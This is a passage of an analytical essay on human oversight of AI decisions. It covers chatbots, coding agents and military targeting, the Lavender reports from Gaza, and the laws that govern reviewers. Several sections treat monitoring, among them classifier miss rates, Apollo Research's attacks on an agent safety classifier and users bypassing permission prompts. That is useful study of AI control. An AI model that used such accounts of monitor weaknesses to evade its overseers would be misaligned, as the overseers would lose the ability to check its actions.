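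No company could hire enough people to review every chatbot message that way. In July 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day, and the number has probably grown since. Spending twenty seconds on each message would take about 1.7 million reviewers working every day of the year, and spending ten minutes would take 52 million. Twenty seconds is hardly enough to read a long answer, let alone the conversation before it, and users would have to wait for every reply.

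Users do review their own messages, and each has only a few on an average day. Their review may be enough for a letter they could have written unaided, but it is a weak check on advice about something they don't understand.

The obvious remedy is to let software pick the messages that people see. If it flags a fraction f of them, the number of reviewers falls to f × N × t / 28,800, so flagging one message in 1,000 cuts 1.7 million reviewers to about 1,700. But that formula leaves out the harm that gets through. Let H be the number of harmful messages a day, c the share of them that the software flags, and r the share of those flagged messages that reviewers recognise as harmful. Then

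harmful messages missed = H × (1 − c × r)

Suppose one message in 100,000 is seriously harmful, which makes H 25,000. The number missed each day would be:

| Share of harmful messages the software flags | Missed if reviewers recognise all of those | Missed if reviewers recognise 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12,500 | 15,000 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 7,000 |
| 99% | 250 | 5,200 |

Hiring more reviewers cannot reduce the numbers in the middle column, because those messages never reach a reviewer. Giving reviewers more time might raise r, but the work would be very dull. If the software flags 90% of the harmful messages, 22,500 of the 2.5 million flagged messages would be harmful, or fewer than one in 100. A reviewer would read 1,440 messages in a shift and ought to stop about 13 of them.

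### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Armed forces have far fewer decisions to review, but they can run out of time too. The best-known claim concerns Israel's use of the Lavender database in Gaza. Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) quotes Yuval Abraham's report, in which a source said they normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, adds that Lavender's list reportedly reached 37,000 names at one point, and that Israeli intelligence reportedly knew the system was only 90% accurate in identifying militants. The sources said the reviews were hasty because the list was long and most people on it were of low importance. The sources were anonymous, and Meyer's magazine, Fortune, could not verify their accounts.

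One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in 26 shifts. A team of 50 spending an hour on each name would need 93 working days, more than four months. If one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and checking each target's sex would have removed only the women among them.

The army rejected these claims. In the statement that Meyer quotes, it denied using any AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives" and said that its strikes followed the rules on proportionality and precautions. It later told The Washington Post, according to Ynetnews, that its AI tools had if anything reduced collateral damage and made a "human-led process" more accurate.

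Some outside researchers also doubt the twenty-second figure. Kahn and colleagues, citing the Post's investigation, believe the reports of seconds-long checks are probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. The Jerusalem Post describes a longer procedure for sites such as tunnels and rocket launchers, in which an intelligence analyst vets the software's recommendation and a senior officer then adds it to a "target bank". These accounts could all be partly true. An officer might spend twenty seconds on a name that an analyst has studied for an hour, or on one that nobody else has studied. Only a record of the time spent at each stage would show which was usual.

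The Post's reporting also suggests why time for review shrinks. A former military leader who worked on the systems said they cut a week of searching satellite images to 30 minutes. If a week means 40 hours, an analyst can now produce 80 recommendations in the time one recommendation used to take, and checking each as carefully as before would require 80 times as many reviewers. According to the NZ Herald's version of the investigation, the army used another tool, Gospel, to refill its target bank quickly so that the campaign could continue without a pause.

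The American campaign against Iran in 2026 put similar pressure on reviewers. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US military reportedly used Maven to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped it attack thousands of targets in a short period. Operation Epic Fury, the Pentagon's name for the campaign, was under way by 28 February and officially ended on 5 May, as LaPorta (2026) reported in *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict*. "Thousands" is too vague to calculate a daily rate. For example, 6,700 targets spread evenly over those 67 days would be 100 a day, but air campaigns are often busiest at the start.

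Faster delivery of information could give commanders more time to think, if they didn't use the time saved for more strikes. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that better target identification means little if volume and speed use up the time people need to catch errors. They note that both the United States and Israel formally have a human who can veto each target. Witnesses gave members of Congress a similar warning in September, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The strike on a school in Minab during the campaign overshadowed that debate.

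On 20 October 2026, Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, told journalists that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in military affairs. He said that AI was shortening the time between identifying and striking a target and letting forces engage an unprecedented number of targets each day (Global Issues, *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare*, 2026). In the formula, N is rising while t is falling. This is an expert's reading of a trend, and measured review times from an actual targeting cell would strengthen it.

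### What people do with ten seconds

Experiments on automation bias give some idea of how well people check a machine's advice in a hurry. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the simple military task of telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then recommended an answer that the researchers had made right or wrong at random. Participants could keep or change their first answer.

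They switched 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the machine. These percentages are not error rates, though, because a switch may also correct a mistake.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, cadets switched to an AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Those totals include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets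 and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

The cadets' result is encouraging for armies but not conclusive. The two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets were volunteers with unusually good reasons to care about the task. Ten rounds in a 12-minute survey also can't show how a reviewer performs in the sixth hour of a shift. Both groups failed to take correct advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues count this as aversion to algorithms, though they accept that some people may have trusted their first answer.

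Under stress, people may also reject a machine's correct output. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

The aircraft experiments don't isolate the effect of time, because the researchers also varied how much of the aircraft participants could see. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) comes closer. Medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above 25%, first alone and then with an AI's advice. They moved to the AI's side of that threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. This corrected a mistake in 29 assessments and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38, about 7% of the total. Under time pressure, experts abandoned correct answers about as often, but the resulting errors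 were larger. The data allowed only a descriptive comparison, so the finding about time is tentative.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the main meta-analysis of human-AI collaboration, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, such as spotting fake reviews, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining the two tended to help when people were already better than the AI, so a human approver may add less as models improve.

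Improving the system may also make the approver less attentive. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote found that people made more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Language models raise the same difficulty. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging a model's answers, concludes that it is hard to help judges who know that the model is usually but not always right.

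It is less certain how far these laboratory results apply at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the outcome, and studies of experts doing their usual kind of task found much weaker evidence or none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable. Someone deciding on a real strike therefore has reasons to be more careful than a paid online participant, but an office worker who wants to dismiss a permission box may not.

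### Supervising a coding agent

The best evidence outside war on how people approve actions one at a time comes from programmers who use software agents, because the software records each click. In its original mode, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

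A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show how well people review commands, since nearly all the commands may have been harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid professional testers use the agent in a test environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a model that labels each command safe or dangerous, blocked 89% of the same commands.

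The overlap between the classifier's misses and the testers' misses is stronger evidence against human review than either percentage. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because agents that stop less often are more useful to its customers. The testers were also not working on their own code. Someone who could lose a year of work might read the request more carefully, and would know which files mattered. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is consistent with the experiment, but it covers only sessions that a safety system had already flagged, and users had chosen their own mode. But even a large improvement on 13.6% could leave most dangerous commands approved.

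Many users have stopped answering approval requests. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (direct instructions to the computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. A rule requiring approval for each action would have to forbid those settings, and users who had already decided not to read the requests would then click to approve more of them.

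In an earlier study by Anthropic, summarised on jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says that experienced users interrupt when something seems unusual. They seem to be moving from in the loop to on the loop. Part of the change may come from the default setting, which was to approve each action. New users may not yet have changed it, according to the text of the study in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

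More interruptions do not prove better supervision, since a user may interrupt to change the design and still overlook a leaked password. But people seem to engage more with larger decisions. When Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of single requests. Some of the rejected plans must have been matters of taste, but the rejections still show that people were reading. A plan also gives a reviewer context that a single command lacks.

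Anthropic's classifier has been the default for most individual and team users since August 2026. It returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Military aviation has accepted a similar division of work. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a carrier. The computer sets the angle, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot watches and remains responsible. Kahn argues more broadly that placing a human in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. The catapult is a favourable case for automation, though, because engineers can test one short manoeuvre far more thoroughly than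 everything a coding agent might do.

### Sampling, triage and drift

If nobody can review every decision, a provider or deployer can check a random sample, let software sort the cases, or watch for changes in the system's overall behaviour.

Sampling needs few reviewers because its precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the traffic. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a harm that affects one message in 100,000, an auditor needs about 300,000 messages. At 20 seconds each, 208 reviewers could read them in a day, whether the chatbot handles a hundred million messages or 2.5 billion. Common errors, such as the wrong notice period in one tenant's letter out of 200, show up in far smaller samples. But sampling directly protects almost nobody, because at 2.5 billion messages a day the sample would contain, on average, three of the 25,000 harmful ones,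 and the reviewers would read those after the users had.

Automated triage can act in time, as a permission request does, but reducing false alarms means missing more harm. In figures Anthropic published for an earlier version of its classifier, the quick first stage stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed about 7% of dangerous ones. After a slower second stage reconsidered the flagged cases, the system stopped only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. The miss rates are rough because they are based on 52 real cases. If a filter for chatbot messages had the same error rates and people spent 20 seconds on each false alarm, the first stage alone would require about 148,000 reviewers, and the software would miss 1,650 harmful messages a day. With both stages, about 7,000 reviewers would be enough, but the software would miss 4,250 harmful messages a day.

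In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Only the user knows for certain what they meant, so asking about their intent is probably a better use of their attention than asking them to judge whether a command is safe.

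People who know about a filter can also try to get around it. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples for two weeks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%.

To learn how much its triage misses, a provider still has to sample the messages the software let through, and a better filter requires a larger sample. If a filter catches 90% of the harmful messages in the example, one in a million of the messages it lets through is harmful, and an auditor needs to read about three million of them for a good chance of seeing a harmful one. If the filter catches 99%, the auditor needs to read about 30 million.

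Watching for system-wide drift means tracking overall figures, such as the share of benefit claims that a model refuses each week. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "over the loop" oversight, where a person sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, and warns that it detects harm to individuals late. It also misses any fault present from the first day, because the figures don't change. Averages can also hide harm to a small group. If wrongful refusals double from 2% to 4% for a group that makes up 1% of claimants, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.02%.

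Drift is easier to see in large systems. When an office handles 1,000 claims a week, a rise in refusals from 2% to 2.2% means two more cases, well within ordinary variation. With a million claims, it means 2,000 more, far beyond what chance would explain. General-purpose AI handles enough cases to make such drift visible, at least where the provider or deployer can measure outcomes. Even an intense bombing campaign involves only about as many decisions as the small office, and analysts may need weeks to learn which strikes went wrong.

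## The law a reviewer applies

More time helps reviewers only if they know what would make a decision wrong. An officer reviewing a strike applies the same legal tests, which states wrote down in 1977, whether the target is a warehouse, a bridge or a radio mast. Someone reviewing a chatbot's answer may have detailed law to apply or almost none, depending on what the answer is for.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

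The tests are in Additional Protocol I, which more than 170 states have joined. The United States and Israel have not, but both accept that similar basic tests bind them as customary law, unwritten rules based on what states consistently do and regard as obligatory.

The rule of distinction limits attacks to combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An attacker who doubts whether a school or a house is being used for military action must presume that it isn't. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one.

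Proportionality concerns the civilians near a lawful target. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected harm to them would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a commander can act lawfully and still be wrong. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who besieged Sarajevo, the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected from the information available. Singapore's delegates relied on the same idea in September when they said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the law does not require perfect prediction.

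Article 57 adds precautions for those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. They must warn civilians if circumstances permit, and must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

Suppose analysts believe the warehouse holds 4,000 shells, about what the enemy's guns in that sector fire in a week. Twelve soldiers guard it, and a bakery shares one of its walls. The building is military only because of how the enemy uses it, so the reviewer needs to know when anybody last saw shells going in. If lorries emptied it yesterday and the enemy has no plans to refill it, the building is civilian again.

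Planners expect a large bomb at noon to kill nine people in the bakery. A smaller bomb at three in the morning would probably kill only the baker on the night shift. Both estimates have to include any deaths caused by the shells exploding, because the planners can foresee that. If the smaller bomb would destroy the shells about as reliably, the duty to take precautions rules out the noon strike. The reviewer must then compare one probable death and a ruined bakery with a week of reduced shelling. Many military lawyers would probably let the strike go ahead. With only 100 shells inside, the same death would be much harder to justify.

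The twelve soldiers do not count as civilian harm. The attacker may generally kill them even while they sleep, unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. This body of law permits killing combatants and some civilians, and a regulator who adopted its tests unchanged would adopt that permission too. Civilian law also tolerates some deaths, such as those from a medicine's known side effects, but patients take medicine for their own benefit and can decline it, while the baker neither benefits from the strike nor has a say in it.

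### How a vague standard gets its content

The American directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" also requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to follow the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The phrase alone does not specify how much checking is enough, but these requirements give an officer definite questions to answer, and another officer can later go through the same questions.

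In the September talks, British delegates gave the clearest account of how human judgement connects to control of a weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, they said that Article 57 requires a person to judge the expected effects and the anticipated advantage, and that "measures of control" on the weapon and its surroundings then put that judgement into practice. Canada's delegates added that this judgement also determines how much control is necessary and whether it should be direct or indirect.

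An officer can probably settle all the legal questions before launching a radar-hunting munition over desert with no civilian radar in range, and then let it search for an hour. Near a town with an airport, the officer would have to shrink the search area, shorten the search or keep a way to stop the munition. The word "appropriate" covers both cases, and the legal tests explain why the second requires more control.

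The tests can also show where a judgement will go out of date. The ICRC asked the September meeting to restore an earlier restriction limiting autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. A working tank remains a military objective, but a warehouse that was one when the judgement was made may no longer be one when the weapon arrives.

The legal tests don't guarantee careful review, since an officer can apply all of them badly in twenty seconds. But the law does provide a shared standard for what counts as a bad review.

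### What European law gives the civilian reviewer

The closest civilian counterpart is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

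One paragraph of Article 14 is similar to the "second pair of eyes" rule that The Cove proposed for strikes. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example from their faces, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

Article 14 gives the overseer the power to reject an output but does not define a bad one. An overseer of hiring software has to find that definition in equality law, and an overseer of medical software in professional standards of care. Like the American standard for weapons, Article 14 works well only where other rules supplement it.

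Article 14 also applies only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines mostly by their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. An annex lists these purposes, including hiring, marking exams, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, asylum and the courts. AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or is itself one of those products, as some medical software is. A system with a listed purpose can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. Article 14 does not cover a general assistant with no listed purpose, however many people use it.

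In 2026 the EU's legislators postponed the high-risk rules before they took effect. The main dates are now:

| Duties under the AI Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| New general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| European Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
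| Listed high-risk uses, including human oversight | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, an employer who screens applicants with AI does not yet have to comply with Article 14, but the company that made the underlying model already has its own duties.

The EU AI Act requires the maker of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties are more like the legal review of a new weapon than the review of a strike, because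 they may make millions of answers safer at once but do not require anyone to look at a particular answer.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

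Courts have narrowed the large loophole that "solely" seems to leave for a company that has an employee click "approve". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

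In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers in Uber's decisions to shut drivers out of its platform for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had been involved. The court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, and applied Article 22 of the GDPR.

A third ruling gives the affected person information they can use to contest a decision. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used their data, and that a formula alone would not be enough.

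These rulings are stricter about nominal review than the law on weapons is. If the reasoning in the SCHUFA case applied to targeting, a risk score on which officers relied heavily would count as the decision, whoever signed the strike order. But Article 22 covers only significant decisions about particular people. Most chatbot output is advice, text or code, and involves no such decision.

### Liability in Europe and the United States

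Liability law matters to a reviewer because a company that may have to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software and AI systems. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely.

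The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a rejected job applicant has to rely on another law. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, which left claims based on carelessness mostly to each country's own law.

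In the United States, a person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the harm. "Reasonable care" is about as vague as "appropriate judgment". Courts decide what it requires by looking at professional practice and earlier cases, and there is far more of both for surgeons than for chatbot makers.

Product liability claims depend partly on whether a chatbot is a product. After a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself, his mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbot he had used heavily. In May 2025, a federal judge let her claims about the app's design go ahead, but distinguished them from complaints about the ideas expressed in the app. The parties settled before a trial could test the distinction.

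States have added rules on particular uses of AI and particular legal defenses. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have been liable for using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring. In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The state also requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which is closer than the other two rules to the EU's duties for general-purpose models.

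### A recipe, a shortlist and a pain in the chest

One person's requests to the same chatbot can fall under several of these laws in one morning. Suppose a user first asks how to preserve garlic in olive oil. The chatbot gives a good recipe but doesn't warn that the bacteria that cause botulism can grow in the jar unless it is kept in the fridge. No European rule requires a person to check the recipe. The provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, but this doesn't supply the missing warning.

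A user who falls ill faces a legal difficulty because courts have treated bad information differently from bad products. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction. The Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the newspaper was not a defective product. An American appeals court reached a similar result in 1991 in a case brought by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*.

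A chatbot's provider is in a weaker position than those publishers, because its own software wrote the mistake and a court might call that a malfunction. But the new directive's preamble still excludes information from the meaning of "product". Until courts decide whether to treat such a mistake as a publisher's error or a product malfunction, someone reviewing recipes for the provider knows the harm to prevent but has little legal guidance on how much checking is enough.

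At work, the user then pastes in 200 job applications and asks for the best ten. Hiring is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. If the provider sells the chatbot for general use but excludes hiring, the employer may change the system's intended purpose by using it to hire, and so legally become the provider, with the provider's duties. It is unclear whether one manager pasting in applications is enough to change the intended purpose. From December 2027, whether anyone had to design human oversight into the process will depend on the answer.

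The GDPR already applies, and it raises a problem with the applicants whom the manager never considers. Even if the manager carefully reads the ten applications the chatbot selected, the chatbot has in effect rejected the other 190 on its own. After the SCHUFA ruling, the employer would have trouble arguing that a human made those rejections. Equality law also gives the manager a way to test the selection itself, for example by checking whether the software has dropped nearly everyone over 50.

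American discrimination law also covers job applicants screened by software. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. A federal court in California let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 it allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. A software company may therefore be held liable for hiring decisions that its customers formally made.

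A user with tightness in the chest asks a chatbot whether seeing a doctor can wait until Monday. If the provider had marketed the chatbot for diagnosis, it would probably be a medical device, and an outside body would usually have to assess it before sale. A general assistant whose provider tells users not to rely on it for medical advice is usually not treated as a medical device. If an emergency department used the same model to rank its patients, the model would be part of a listed high-risk system.

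Someone who asks the chatbot about their own chest pain at home has to review the answer themselves. A doctor who asked the same question about a patient would still owe the ordinary duty of care. That duty is also vaguely worded, but the medical profession has guidelines on chest pain that the doctor can compare with the answer.

Different laws can apply to the same provider and the same model, depending on what an answer is for. A targeting officer knows before opening the file that the three tests apply. But a provider has to work out the purpose of an answer before it can know which law applies, and it often can't tell from the wording of the request. For example, "Rank these people by suitability" could refer to applicants for a job, tenants for a flat or players for a five-a-side team.

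### No agreed rule on human control

States agree on the three legal tests, but they have never agreed on a binding rule about how much control a person must keep over an autonomous weapon.

Experts adopted a consensus report in September 2026, but states still disagreed about what it obliges them to do. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, stated for the record in the United Nations transcript that "must" in the text reflects only obligations each state already has. Delegates also disagreed over the practical measures, such as limits on where and for how long a weapon operates. The ICRC considered all of them a necessary minimum, while Canada denied that they were existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional.

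Even the description of the weapons leaves open what counts as part of one. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari illustrates the change with a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the old wording the station was not part of the weapon. Sari argues that the new wording could include sensors and software merely because they can contribute to an attack, and that states might then have to conduct legal reviews of them as parts of a weapon. The group's chair maintained that the two wordings meant the same thing.

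In November the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. Most wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, and halfway through the conference Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). According to Løvold, a majority backed a proposal to finish a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states would have accepted a one-year deadline. Austria had argued in September that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing.

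The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Russia and the United States opposed a clear mandate for a binding treaty. By Thursday evening, according to Løvold, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone.

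The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the work should take two years, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He still expected the instrument to distinguish weapons that the law forbids from those that states can regulate, although the wording for this had disappeared from the text overnight.

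Reactions to the mandate depended on what people had hoped for. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry calling it a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the ICRC's is useful to a reviewer, because it means no new rule is coming soon.

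This outcome weakens any argument that civilian regulators should copy an established military rule of human control, because no such rule exists. It weakens the three tests much less. Russia, which sees no need for further restrictions, told the September preparatory meeting that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that human control helps to ensure compliance, according to the United Nations transcript. It wanted states to choose the form of that control themselves.

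States still dispute whether the tests require a human. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which in 1977 could only have meant people. On one reading, a person must therefore make the legal judgements for each attack. A looser reading allows a person to make the same judgements when setting the weapon's limits, provided that the effects stay within what that person foresaw.

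### A loose test and some stronger rights

Proportionality is an imprecise standard because military advantage and civilian lives have no common unit. A committee that advised the Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would give them the same relative weight. In *Unreliable Protection*, a 2020 experimental study by Daniel Statman and colleagues, military and academic experts judged the same scenarios and disagreed widely about how much civilian harm was acceptable.

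Yuval Abraham's reporting on Gaza suggests how loosely the law's wording can be interpreted. His sources said that early in the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a single junior militant. The army replied that it assesses proportionality individually for each target. If the sources were right, a reviewer could have followed the procedure exactly and still approved strikes that many lawyers would call unlawful.

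Proportionality is loosest in the middle of the range. Hardly anyone would defend killing 200 civilians to destroy 100 shells, or refuse to destroy a major arsenal because it would break a farmer's window. Precautions are easier to apply than proportionality because they often compare two ways of doing the same thing. The reviewer can prefer the night strike on the warehouse because one death is fewer than nine, without deciding how many shells a life is worth. An employer can likewise compare two screening methods that find equally good candidates and prefer the one that rejects far fewer older applicants.

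Civilian law also gives the person affected by a decision more ways to challenge it than humanitarian law does. A person on a target list has no right to know about it, see the evidence or answer it, and it is hard to see how an army at war could grant these rights. Someone refused a loan in the EU can ask for an explanation, put their case to a human and go to court, though they may not get a remedy in practice. These rights also help reviewers find doubtful cases, because the people who know that something is wrong can report it.

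But they depend on a decision about a particular person. The rejected applicant can challenge the employer once they learn of the rejection, but a pupil who gradually learned less because a chatbot supplied the answers may never realize it, and has no decision to contest.

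## Military command and commercial distribution

A legal test restrains a reviewer only if somebody can make the reviewer apply it. Armed forces are well placed to enforce such a test because one organisation buys the weapon, tests it, decides which units may have it, orders them when to use it, withdraws it if it fails and punishes people who disobey. The company behind a chatbot can do some of this faster than an army can, but most of the chatbot's users are customers who can leave if they dislike the rules.

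### The American directive, step by step

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the most detailed public example of military control over autonomous weapons and the source of the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced one from 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. The directive specifies who must approve such a weapon and what they must check first.

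If the US Army wants a radar-hunting munition that can search an area for an hour, its staff must first establish whether the directive applies. The directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, lethal or not, so it applies to this munition. It excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, and systems that are not weapons. It would therefore exclude a laser-guided bomb that hit the artillery warehouse and, on the usual reading, the software that picked the warehouse out of satellite images.

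The staff must then classify the munition. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. "Any radar in this area" is a class of targets rather than a specific group, so the munition counts as autonomous.

Some weapons can skip the most senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons can, and so can supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones against incoming attacks, and devices that act on equipment without lethal or physical force, for example by jamming it. The Army's munition fits none of these descriptions, so it needs approval twice:

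| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Who approves** | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| **Human judgement** | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the controls, doctrine and training allow for it |
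| **Failures** | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
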